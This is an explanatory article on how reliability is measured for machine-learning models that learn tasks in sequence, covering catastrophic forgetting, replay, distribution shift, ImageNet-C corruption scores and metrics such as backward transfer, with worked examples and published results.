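# Testing whether models that learn in sequence stay reliable under distribution shift and corrupted inputs

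## What is a sequential learner, and what would make it reliable?

A sequential learner is a machine-learning model that learns from tasks or batches of data as they arrive, one after another, instead of from a single fixed dataset. Some keep learning once they are in use. The field that studies them is called continual learning.

Suppose a company trains a car's vision system on footage of city streets. Later it trains the same neural network on country roads and sends the update to every car. That winter, one of the cars drives through the city in snow, with road salt on its camera lens. The country training may have made the network worse at handling city streets, and the snow and salt make the images unlike those in either dataset. If a tester checked the network on clear city streets after the update but in snow only before it, those tests don't cover the updated network in a snowy city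 with a dirty lens.

Regulators already deal with parts of this problem. In 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) upgraded its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. NHTSA was concerned that the software might not detect that poor visibility was degrading its performance, and so might not warn the driver in time. The agency had reports of nine incidents possibly linked to the issue, including one fatal crash and two with injuries, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

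### Three settings

Most research uses something simpler than a car. Image classification remains the main domain for continual-learning studies, according to *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026). A typical experiment splits an existing image dataset into groups of classes and presents them to the model one group at a time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sorts such experiments into three settings, based on what the model receives at test time and what it has to infer.

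In task-incremental learning, the model receives the task's identity with each input, so it learns a function f(x, task) → y. Learning the piano and then the violin is similar, since the player always knows which instrument to play. A developer could avoid forgetting by training a separate network for each task, so the hard part is to outperform those networks by using what the tasks have in common.

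In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, and the model must learn f(x) → y without a task label. One of the paper's examples is learning to drive in different weather. In class-incremental learning, the model must choose among all classes seen so far, again without a task label, so it learns f(x) → (task, y). A network that learned cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later, must tell a cat from a cow, although no stage of its training included both.

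The country-road update combines a new domain, lorries against hedges, with what may be a new class, tractors. Research attention has been uneven. Lomonaco and Carta (2023), in *Continual Learning Beyond Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Scenarios*, counted 2,230 Google Scholar hits for class-incremental learning, 934 for task-incremental and only 543 for domain-incremental, the setting closest to changing weather. Keyword counts measure attention only roughly, but the order is clear enough.

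The choice of setting can determine the result. The table gives accuracies that van de Ven and colleagues measured on Split MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits presented as five successive pairs. Joint training, in which the network sees all tasks at once, is the baseline for measuring how much accuracy is lost in sequential training.

| Setting | What the model must decide | Plain sequential training | With 100 stored examples per class | Joint training |
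|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which digit of a known pair | 84% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | First or second digit of an unknown pair | 60% | 94% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of ten digits | 20% | 89% | 98.2% |

Plain sequential training scores almost exactly 20% in the class-incremental row, which is what a network would score if it recognised only the last two digits it had learned. On a harder set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the class-incremental scores were 8% for plain training, 38% with stored examples and 50% for joint training.

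### Forgetting and replay

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error on the current data, and nothing in that procedure protects the values that earlier tasks depended on. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small adjustments would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, instead found drastic forgetting after even a little training on new data. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount this history in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* and point out that the same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved, so lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

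Researchers often measure forgetting with backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks from when the model learned each one to the end of training. A task whose accuracy falls from 99% to 80% contributes −19 points.

The most popular remedy imitates interleaving by mixing earlier examples, kept in a small store called a replay buffer, into later training. The network then minimises the sum of its errors on the current and stored data. In the basic recipe that Lomonaco and Carta describe, the buffer has a fixed size. After each batch of data, randomly chosen new examples replace randomly chosen old ones, so that every batch so far has a roughly equal share of the buffer.

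*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) shows theoretically that even replaying all the old data does not always prevent forgetting, and that learning the tasks with the stronger signal first can help. Its experiments use synthetic data, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how common they are. Methods that reduce forgetting also often make the network worse at learning anything new, a trade-off known as the stability-plasticity dilemma.

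### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. It occurs whenever q(x, y) ≠ p(x, y), where p denotes probabilities in the training data, q denotes probabilities in use, x is an input and y is its correct label. The joint probability factors as p(y|x)p(x) or as p(x|y)p(y), and the standard names for types of shift depend on which factor changes. These definitions follow Carta's lecture slides, *Continual Learning Scenarios, evaluation, and metrics*.

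Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation from input to label does not: q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y|x) = p(y|x). Snow on a familiar street is roughly this. Label shift, which Carta calls prior probability shift, means that the classes occur in new proportions while each class looks as it did before: q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x|y) = p(x|y). Country roads have fewer pedestrians, and a model that has absorbed city frequencies may report too many of them. Concept shift means that the right answer for the same input changes: q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x), with q(x) = p(x). If a town changes what a road marking means, a perfectly clear image of it now needs a different label. (Where the class produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms, concept shift refers instead to a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed.)

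Concept shift matters for replay because the buffer may hold labels that are no longer true. Lomonaco and Carta warn of this under what they call real drift, where the world itself changes. Most continual-learning research assumes virtual drift, where the world stays fixed and the model sees different parts of it at different times. All forgetting is bad under that assumption, but a safe system needs to forget some things under real drift. For example, a test that rewards a model for remembering an outdated road marking would score the wrong behaviour as a success.

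### Corruption, attack and damaged training data

A corruption is damage to an input, such as noise, blur or compression, that leaves its correct answer unchanged. Severity is the strength of a corruption, which testers usually set at one of five levels. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs, corrupted accuracy is accuracy on corrupted versions of the same inputs, and the robustness gap is clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy. A classifier that scores 95% on clean images and 70% on foggy versions of them has a gap of 25 points. Corruption is close to covariate shift, but less so at high severity, because the input may no longer contain enough information to determine the correct answer. For example, an image of a cyclist in thick fog keeps its correct label, but the cyclist may no longer be visible in the pixels.

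Natural corruption differs from an adversarial perturbation, a small change that someone designs to make a particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, who built a widely used corruption benchmark, put the difference in two formulas. For a classifier f:

- corruption robustness is the average, over corruptions c, of P( f(c(x)) = y )
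- adversarial robustness is the minimum, over perturbations δ smaller than a budget b, of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Corruption robustness is a classifier's average performance over corruptions, weighted roughly by how often they occur in the real world. The benchmark's corruptions include snow, fog and frost on a lens, none of which depends on the classifier. Adversarial robustness is performance under the worst-case perturbation, which is tailored to the classifier. A good score on one measure is not evidence about the other. Readers of older papers may need to check which kind is meant, because Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that many authors had come to use "robustness" only for the adversarial kind.

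It also matters whether corruption enters through the test inputs or the training data. Salt on the lens during a drive corrupts test inputs, and its direct effect ends when someone cleans the lens. If the company trains on that footage, the salt has corrupted the training data too, and can change the network's behaviour even on clean images. Training data can be corrupted accidentally, such as by a faulty sensor, or deliberately, which security researchers call data poisoning. In test-time adaptation, a model updates itself on unlabelled inputs while in use, so its test inputs are also its training data.

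### What reliability means

Engineers defined reliability long before continual learning existed. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines it as the "probability of performing as required for the time interval (t1, t2), under given conditions", written R(t1, t2). The conditions include the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance. In *Reliability*, a short NASA note, Adams divides a complete statement of reliability into four parts: a probability, an intended function, a time and a set of conditions. The note's example is a radio navigation unit with a 0.9991 probability of operating as specified for the next 10 hours in flight.

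By comparison, "95% accurate" is mostly uninformative, because it specifies no conditions beyond whatever was in the test set. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of images in clear weather and 60% in snow. The same classifier has an overall accuracy of 96% where 5% of driving is in snow, and 83% where 40% is. Averages over tasks have the same defect. In the extreme case given by van de Ven and colleagues, a model that scores 0% on one task and 100% on another has the same mean as a model with the reverse scores.

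Accuracy also doesn't account for how long a system must run. Suppose a classifier is right on 99.99% of video frames, its errors are independent, and any error counts as a failure. The chance of getting through 10,000 frames without an error is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, and at ten frames a second that is under 17 minutes of driving. Real systems break both assumptions. Errors cluster because conditions such as fog last for minutes, and a misread frame may do no harm if the system reads the next one correctly before the car acts. So we can't convert accuracy to reliability, or the reverse, without knowing how errors cluster and which ones cause failures.

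An accuracy score also does not set a tolerable failure rate. Someone has to decide how often the system may fail on a journey of a given length, and then show that it fails less often than that. Even an average lifetime is not enough to show this. Adams compares two products that both last 100 hours on average. One has exponentially distributed failure times, and the other has normally distributed failure times with a standard deviation of 40 hours. Over a 10-hour mission, their reliabilities are 0.905 and 0.988, so the first is nearly eight times as likely to fail.

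NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, also distinguishes accuracy, robustness and reliability. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". A small robustness gap is therefore evidence about the conditions in a reliability statement, but the statement still needs a time period and an acceptable failure rate.

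Operators sometimes limit the conditions in which a system runs. In 2026 Waymo recalled robotaxis whose software might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, while the company worked on a remedy, it tightened the weather limits on where and when the cars could operate and updated their maps. These restrictions can make the service more reliable without improving how the software handles a flood.

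### Why updates complicate matters

Electropedia notes that engineers usually assume the item is in working order at the start of the interval. Every update to a sequential learner puts that assumption in doubt. If an update arrives at time u, the reliability over the whole period is the old version's reliability up to u multiplied by the new version's reliability from u onwards. Tests on the old version provide evidence about only the first factor.

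*Out-of-distribution forgetting* (2023) shows how much accuracy on a task can fall as a network learns later ones. Guo, Chen and Yu trained networks on the ten handwritten digits one at a time, and put a faint four-pixel square in the corner of 90% of the training images of the digit 3. The labels stayed correct and the test images had no square. With a method that restricts changes to the network's parameters, accuracy on the digit 3 fell from 92.9% straight after the network learned it to 51.9% after six more digits. In a control run without squares, it fell from 99.5% to 89.3%. With a replay method, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 72.2%, compared with a fall from 99.3% to 90.2% in its control.

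On small colour photographs, the same replay method lost less to the squares, ending at 46.8% against 54.8% for the control. But its scores on the early test were nearly the same, at 95.1% with the squares and 95.4% without. The same damage had a negligible effect under joint training and on a method that keeps separate parameters for separate tasks. The harm came from the later learning, so a test taken before that learning could not have detected it.

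Ordinary software updates raise a milder version of the problem. Waymo's robotaxis had been passing stopped school buses, and the company said it had updated its software to prevent this. The Austin school district then reported five more incidents in November 2025, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* dates the rollout of the recall remedy to between 5 and 17 November, so some of the incidents may have involved cars still running older software, which weakens the evidence that the fix failed. To tell whether the fix failed or had not yet reached the cars, an investigator would need to know which version each car was running at the time.

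## How is a corruption test built and scored?

A tester can turn any test set into a corruption test by damaging the inputs in a controlled way and keeping the labels. For images, the usual template is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made from the validation images of ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. They also released smaller versions such as CIFAR-10-C, which uses tiny photographs in ten classes. CIFAR-100-C is built the same way with 100 classes and appears in continual-learning papers.

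### The corruptions

ImageNet-C has 15 main corruption types in four groups.

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most of the corruption types imitate problems that occur in real cameras or image files. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and motion blur comes from a fast-moving camera. Software generates each of the 15 types at five severities, making 75 damaged versions of every image. Some details vary at random within a severity, so each foggy image has a different fog pattern. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

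Corruption at severity 5 often hides the object, such as a cyclist in thick fog. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering the internal representations of image models, leaves that level out for this reason.

Networks under test should not have trained on these corruptions, because Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how a network copes with damage it has not seen before. They allowed training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and asked researchers to state whether they had trained on the test corruptions. For tuning, they supplied four spare types, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Later tests don't always keep the spare types separate. *LCA* (Tran, Vargas and Than, 2026), a continual-learning paper, averages accuracy over 19 types on CIFAR-100-C, which is the number of main and spare types combined.

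Breaking the rule against training on the test's distortions can change a score a great deal. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) devised six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. They then fine-tuned a large vision model on training images with the same distortions. Its average accuracy on the six rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. They ran the experiment to check that the distorted images still held enough information to classify. But anyone who saw only the 88% could mistake familiarity with six distortions for general robustness. The same doubt applies, less strongly, when the training distortions only resemble the test's.

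### Small perturbations

ImageNet-C measures whether an answer is right. Its companion, ImageNet-P, measures whether the answer stays the same while an image changes slightly. Each image becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames, in which it might slide sideways one pixel at a time, tilt or brighten. The benchmark has ten such perturbations, and its main score is the flip probability, the chance that the predicted class changes from one frame to the next:

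- FP = P( f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁) )

For noise, where successive frames are unrelated, the test compares each prediction with the one for the clean first frame rather than the previous one. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, had a flip probability of 15.6% on sequences that changed the picture's scale, meaning its prediction changed about once every six frames.

The flip rate formula doesn't use the correct label, so a network that gave every image the same label would get a perfect score of zero. Tran and colleagues instead score CIFAR-100-P, the 100-class version, by accuracy on the perturbed images, and average that with their CIFAR-100-C accuracy. Their combined number doesn't measure flips, so it isn't comparable with a flip rate.

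Small edits still affect much newer models. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of edit, including JPEG compression and brightness changes, to the inputs of six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta. They examined the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent images, and found that the models were generally not robust. The edits also reduced accuracy on tasks that used the embeddings.

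### Corruption error

To combine 75 error rates into one number, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Let E(s, c) be the share of images that a model gets wrong at severity s of corruption c. For a model f, with sums over the five severities:

- corruption error: CE(c) = Σ E_f(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)
- mean corruption error (mCE): the average of CE(c) over the 15 types
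- relative corruption error: Σ [E_f(s, c) − E_f(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

The benchmark multiplies these ratios by 100, so AlexNet always scores 100 and lower scores are better. The relative mCE is the average of the 15 relative errors.

Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for how difficult each corruption type is. AlexNet's average error was 92.3% on impulse noise and 56.5% on brightness, so the same raw error is a better result on impulse noise. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, scored 83 on impulse noise and 57 on brightness, which correspond to errors of about 77% and 32%. Multiplying each of its 15 scores by AlexNet's error on that type and averaging the results shows that ResNet-50 got about 61% of the images wrong. Its mCE of 76.7 is easy to misread as that percentage.

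Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives some corruptions more weight in the average than others. One extra percentage point of error on brightness raises mCE about 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise, because AlexNet made fewer errors on brightness. In the relative version the factor is nearly four, because brightness raised AlexNet's error by only 13 points and impulse noise raised it by 49. A small denominator can produce very high scores. SqueezeNet, a compact network, had a relative corruption error of 229 on JPEG compression, where AlexNet's error rose by only 17 points.

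Any reference model will do, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out. Even an imaginary one that is always wrong would work, and would turn mCE into a plain average error. Later papers have used this freedom, so two numbers called mCE may not be comparable:

- *VITA* (2022) divides by AlexNet's errors on ImageNet-C, but uses the name mCE for a plain average error on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.
- *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) writes the formula for any baseline and chooses corruptions to suit the domain.
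- *uTHCD-C* (2026), a test on handwritten Tamil characters, divides by the errors of a network called VGG16-BN.

On the Tamil test, a small network called MnasNet had a clean accuracy above 97%, but its corruption error was 85% higher than the reference's (a score of 1.85).

### Where vision models stand

The original results, from 2019, are now dated. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE rose to 105. Corruption lowered AlexNet's accuracy by about 35 percentage points and ResNet-50's by about 37. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better clean accuracy explained most of the improvement under corruption. However, a much larger network, ResNeXt-101, improved on both measures, with an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

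Scores are far lower now. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a Meta vision model with 7 billion parameters, compares that model with other leading models. The researchers froze each model and trained a simple classifier on top of it, using ImageNet's ordinary training images.

| Model | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
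| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |

An mCE of 19.6 means DINOv3 misclassified roughly 15% of corrupted images, against 11.6% of clean ones. Its robustness gap is around four points, about a ninth of ResNet-50's. Clean accuracy also predicts corruption scores poorly within this group. SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, but its mCE is about 50% higher.

These models are very large, and a car or phone may have to run a small one. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) reports an mCE of 31.4 for the large version of DINOv2, 42.8 for the base version and 54.3 for the small version. The small version misclassifies 19% of clean images and roughly 43% of corrupted ones.

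It is also unclear how much of the progress comes from generalisation. Li and colleagues argue that models trained on images from the web have already seen blur, noise and compression, so ImageNet-C no longer tests them on anything new. They found pictures resembling all four of ImageNet-C's corruption groups in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images. On a standard measure of distance between image sets, the distance from LAION-400M was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for images with their own six distortions.

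Models did worse on the six new distortions, but this is weak evidence that exposure explains the older scores, because Li and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They tuned the highest intensity until either people or a vision model could only guess. The best models still matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of these distortions. Exposure probably can't explain this, because the distortions were rare or absent in web data.

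Models that answer questions about pictures are more vulnerable to particular kinds of corruption. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models on 133 kinds of altered image. On a test that relies heavily on the picture, a mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. The worst resampling and geometric distortions lowered it by up to 34 points. The study doesn't cover the strongest closed models of late 2026.

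### Absolute and relative scores

Suppose model A gets 20% of clean inputs and 50% of corrupted inputs wrong, while model B gets 40% and 60% wrong. Corruption raises B's error rate by less (20 points rather than 30), but B is worse on both kinds of input.

| Score | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute: corrupted error | 50% | 60% | How often is the model wrong on damaged inputs? |
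| Difference: corrupted error minus clean error | 30 points | 20 points | How much accuracy does the damage cost? |
| Ratio: corrupted error divided by clean error | 2.5 | 1.5 | By what factor does the damage multiply errors? |

If B is the reference model, A's corruption error is 50/60, or 83%, and its relative corruption error is 30/20, or 150%. So A looks better than B on the first score and much worse on the second, as ResNet-50 did against AlexNet.

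The absolute scores are enough to choose between A and B. If a share q of inputs is corrupted, A is wrong on 20 + 30q per cent of all inputs and B on 40 + 20q per cent, so A has the lower error rate for every q from 0 to 1. The difference between a model's clean and corrupted error rates is useful for other purposes, such as working out whether a new model does better in fog because it is less sensitive to fog or because it is better at everything. An operator can also use it to work out how far performance will fall below the clean test result in bad weather.

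The robustness gap, the difference between clean and corrupted accuracy, is a risky target for a sequential learner because forgetting can shrink it. Suppose later training cuts a network's accuracy on an old task from 95% to 60% on clean images and from 70% to 50% on foggy ones. The gap falls from 25 points to 10, although the network has become worse on both.

Ratios, in contrast, exaggerate changes in small numbers. A model whose error rises from 1% to 3% has a ratio of 3, worse than A's, yet it still gives 98% as many correct answers as before. Saxena and colleagues divide each accuracy drop by the accuracy that a model gains from seeing the picture. This is sensible for models that can guess some answers from the text alone, but the gain can be small. On a set of 532 harder questions, one model gained only 7.1 points from the pictures. Its average score under corruption was −6.8%, meaning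 that it did better with damaged images, but only by two or three correct answers.

### Two references at once

In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) address the A and B problem in trajectory prediction, forecasting where road users will go next. They observe that a weak predictor "can degrade little simply because it had little to lose", so they report two scores, each measured against a different reference.

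They took about 45,000 scenarios from Waymo's public driving data and split them in three ways, each of which kept one kind of scenario out of training. One split held out the 15% of scenarios with the highest safety-relevance scores, and another held out distinctive road layouts. The third held out the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, then removed those users from the test, which should ideally leave the prediction unchanged. The researchers also trained each model on a random split with no deliberate shift. For any error measure, the two ratios are:

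- quality = error of a minimal predictor / error of the model
- stability = error of the same model in the no-shift setting / error of the model in the shifted setting

The minimal predictor is a small network that learns only from the car's own movements, without a map or other road users. On the held-out road layouts, for example, the best of six guesses by the Wayformer model ended an average of 2.93 metres from the true position. The average was 7.68 metres for the minimal predictor and 2.33 metres for Wayformer in the no-shift setting. The quality ratio is therefore 2.6 and the stability ratio is 0.79, where higher is better for both.

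The full score is the geometric mean of the ratios on familiar and held-out scenarios, averaged over five error measures and the three splits.

| Predictor | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Minimal predictor | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The minimal predictor ranks last on quality but first on stability, much like model B. The difference between quality and stability matters for safety. On the safety-relevant split, AutoBot's predicted collision rate rose by 45% between familiar and held-out scenarios, from 0.022 to 0.032. MTR's rose by only 28%, but it reached 0.070, more than twice AutoBot's rate.

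The quality and stability scores can still hide problems. Wayformer has the best quality score even though it predicted more collisions than the minimal predictor on all three held-out sets, because its accuracy on distances outweighed the collisions in the average. The stability score depends on the difficulty of the scenarios as well as the effect of the shift. The held-out road layouts were mostly simple, straight roads, and the minimal predictor's final error was lower there (7.7 metres) than in the no-shift test (10.7 metres). ImageNet-C largely avoids this problem because its clean and corrupted images show the same scenes. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per split, so small differences in stability may be due to chance.

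A minimal predictor that assumes constant velocity would be easier to interpret, but Navarro and colleagues note that it performs so poorly that differences between good models would be less informative.

### What an average assumes

Corruption robustness is meant to reflect how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but benchmark designers rarely know those frequencies. A plain average over ImageNet-C weights all 15 corruption types equally, and all five severities within each type equally, as if the heaviest fog were as common as the lightest. Noise gets 20% of the total weight, and blur, weather and digital corruptions get about 27% each. Dividing by AlexNet's errors changes these weights but doesn't base them on real-world frequencies.

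Changing the weights given to each type of corruption can change which model scores better. Suppose one model gets 20% of foggy images and 60% of noisy images wrong, and another gets 40% and 30% wrong. With equal weights, the second model has the lower average error, 35% against 40%. If fog is nine times as common as noise and is weighted accordingly, the first model has the lower average error, 24% against 39%.

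Some corruptions also test nearly the same thing. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) says that two corruptions overlap when networks' robustness to one correlates with their robustness to the other. Gaussian, shot and impulse noise seem to overlap, since their corruption errors were within six points of one another for each of the seven networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tabulated. A method that reduces sensitivity to noise may therefore improve three of the 15 scores at once, while a method that helps only with fog improves one.

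The same severity level can also be harsher for one corruption than for another. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) calibrated six new sensor faults by measuring how much each one changed the image, but at severity 5 the faults were still often harsher than the natural corruptions. Raising the severity can also increase error much more for some corruptions than for others. In *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of crowd-counting models, defocusing distant parts of the scene raised error by 18% at the lowest severity and 182% at the highest, while the effects of several other corruptions changed much less between levels.

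Averages can also hide rare but severe failures. On the picture-based test in *VLM-RobustBench*, Molmo2-8B had the third-best average of nine models but also the largest single drop, at 33.9 points. If a camera's software applied the alteration that caused this drop to every frame, the average would be a poor guide to the model's performance. A table of errors for each corruption and severity is more useful to an operator, who can weight the entries by local conditions and check the worst ones separately.

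## How is robustness measured across a sequence of tasks?

A corruption score describes one fixed model, but a sequential learner changes with every task. Testers therefore have to record both the task the learner had just finished and the task the test came from. They usually do this with an accuracy matrix, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) set out in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Its entry R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i.

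To measure robustness, a tester adds two indices, corruption type c and severity s, to get R(i, j, c, s). The invented example below has three tasks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then corrupted accuracy averaged over all corruption types and severities.

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90% / 70% | | |
| Task 2 | 84% / 58% | 88% / 66% | |
| Task 3 | 80% / 50% | 82% / 54% | 92% / 72% |

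If a learner trains on ten tasks and is tested after each task i on every task j it has trained on so far, there are 55 pairs (i, j). Each pair needs one clean test and, with ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types at five severities, 75 corrupted ones. The full results contain 4,180 accuracies, so most papers report summaries.

### Summarising the matrix

Four summaries are common. For T tasks:

- average accuracy after stage k: A(k) = (1/k) Σ R(k, j), over tasks j = 1 to k. The final average accuracy is A(T).
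- average incremental accuracy: (1/T) Σ A(k), over stages k = 1 to T
- backward transfer: (1/(T−1)) Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], over tasks j = 1 to T−1
- forgetting: (1/(T−1)) Σ [max R(i, j) − R(T, j)], over the same tasks, where the maximum is over stages i before the last

On clean images, the example has a final average accuracy of 84.7%, an average incremental accuracy of 86.9% and a backward transfer of −8 points. Average incremental accuracy is often higher than final average accuracy because it includes early stages, when the learner has had little time to forget.

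*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) introduced the forgetting formula to compare a learner with its own past best. In the paper's example, accuracy on the first task starts at 70%, then goes to 80%, 60% and 50% as the learner trains on three more tasks. Backward transfer is −20 points, but forgetting is 30 points, because training on the second task had temporarily raised accuracy on the first to 80%.

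These names are not standardised. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) calculates backward transfer as the average of the entries below the diagonal, without subtracting anything. The three-task example scores 82% by that formula and −8 points by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2023) extended the final average to corrupted inputs in *MetaMix*. They define corruption robustness for N tasks as:

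- (1/N) Σ E[ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ], over tasks k = 1 to N

Here x and y are a test image and its label from task k, and E is the expectation over corruptions c. In practice, corruption robustness is accuracy averaged over five severities, then 15 corruption types, then the tasks. None of the 15 types appears in training. Backward transfer is also calculated from the corrupted accuracies. In the example, corruption robustness is 58.7% and corrupted backward transfer is −16 percentage points.

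Neither formula includes clean accuracy, so a backward transfer of −16 could mean that the learner has forgotten the earlier tasks, or that it is still accurate on their clean images but has become more sensitive to corruption.

### Forgetting or lost robustness?

A tester who has both clean and corrupted accuracies can separate the two. Corrupted accuracy is clean accuracy minus the robustness gap, so subtracting the later values from the earlier ones gives:

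- fall in corrupted accuracy = fall in clean accuracy + growth of the robustness gap

On task 1 in the example, clean accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and corrupted accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to 30. Of the 20 points of corrupted accuracy lost, 10 are ordinary forgetting (the drop in clean accuracy) and 10 are lost robustness (the growth in the gap). Averages over tasks can be split the same way, so the corrupted backward transfer of −16 consists of 8 points of forgetting and 8 of lost robustness.

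A robot-control experiment shows how uneven the split can be. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained Pi0, a pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, on four suites of tasks. The model learned the tasks in each suite one at a time, with a replay buffer that kept 1,000 frames from each task. The researchers then tested every saved version of the model on the original tasks and on seven kinds of altered task, including new camera angles, different lighting, sensor noise and reworded instructions. Some of these changes go beyond corruption, but the same calculation applies.

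Their forgetting score averages the drop in success rate over all later stages, not just the last one. Chaudhry and colleagues' sequence of 70%, 80%, 60% and 50% would score about 7 points. The last column below is the second column minus the first.

| Task suite | Forgetting, original tasks | Forgetting, altered tasks | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2.6 points | 40 points | 37 points |
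| Object | −0.5 | 48 | 49 |
| Goal | −1.7 | 42 | 44 |
| LIBERO-10 | −3.6 | 16 | 20 |

Nearly all the drop in performance on altered tasks came from lost robustness. On a standard test, the models would have shown almost no forgetting, and a slight improvement on three suites. Ruiz and colleagues suspected beforehand that replay might reduce robustness, since the buffer holds examples only from the original conditions.

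The split divides up the lost accuracy but doesn't identify what caused the loss. It assumes that forgetting lowers accuracy by the same number of points on corrupted images as on clean ones. This is a convention, and a tester could instead assume that forgetting shrinks both accuracies by the same proportion. Task 1's corrupted accuracy would then have fallen from 70% to 62.2% through forgetting alone, so forgetting would account for 7.8 of the 20 lost points and lost robustness for the other 12.2. Either convention is defensible if the tester states it and publishes all four accuracies.

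The growth term can also be negative, because forgetting can shrink the gap. For the forgetful network whose gap on foggy images fell from 25 points to 10, the split is 35 points of forgetting and −15 of lost robustness. This split is exact for backward transfer, but not always for forgetting measured from the best past accuracy, because clean and corrupted accuracy may peak at different stages.

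### A learner at chance has nothing to forget

Backward transfer can make a useless learner look stable. Wang and colleagues' Split-CIFAR100-C divides 100 classes into ten tasks of ten, so a learner that receives the task label can score 10% by guessing. The figures below are for this benchmark with task labels provided, and the backward transfer values come from the supplementary material for *MetaMix*. The baseline is the replay method DER++, to which DeepAugment and MetaMix each add a way of altering training images.

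| Method | Final corrupted accuracy | Backward transfer | Average accuracy when first learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.60% | −0.74 | 11.3% |
| DeepAugment | 11.04% | −22.80 | 31.6% |
| MetaMix | 66.43% | −19.67 | 84.1% |

The baseline's accuracy on corrupted inputs was barely above chance to begin with, so it could fall by only about one point. This makes the baseline look far better than MetaMix when the two are compared on backward transfer alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that backward transfer is "no longer a meaningful metric" when accuracies differ this much.

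Backward transfer becomes informative once the starting accuracy is known. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy when tasks were first learned, which can be calculated from the other two columns. Because every task except the last contributes to backward transfer, this average is the final average minus (T−1)/T times backward transfer. For MetaMix, that is 66.43 + 0.9 × 19.67, or 84.1%. The baseline and DeepAugment have almost equal final scores, but the same calculation shows that the baseline never learned to classify corrupted images, whereas DeepAugment learned to some extent and then lost nearly all of it.

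The table can't show how much of MetaMix's 19.67-point loss was ordinary forgetting, because that would require clean accuracies from the same stages.

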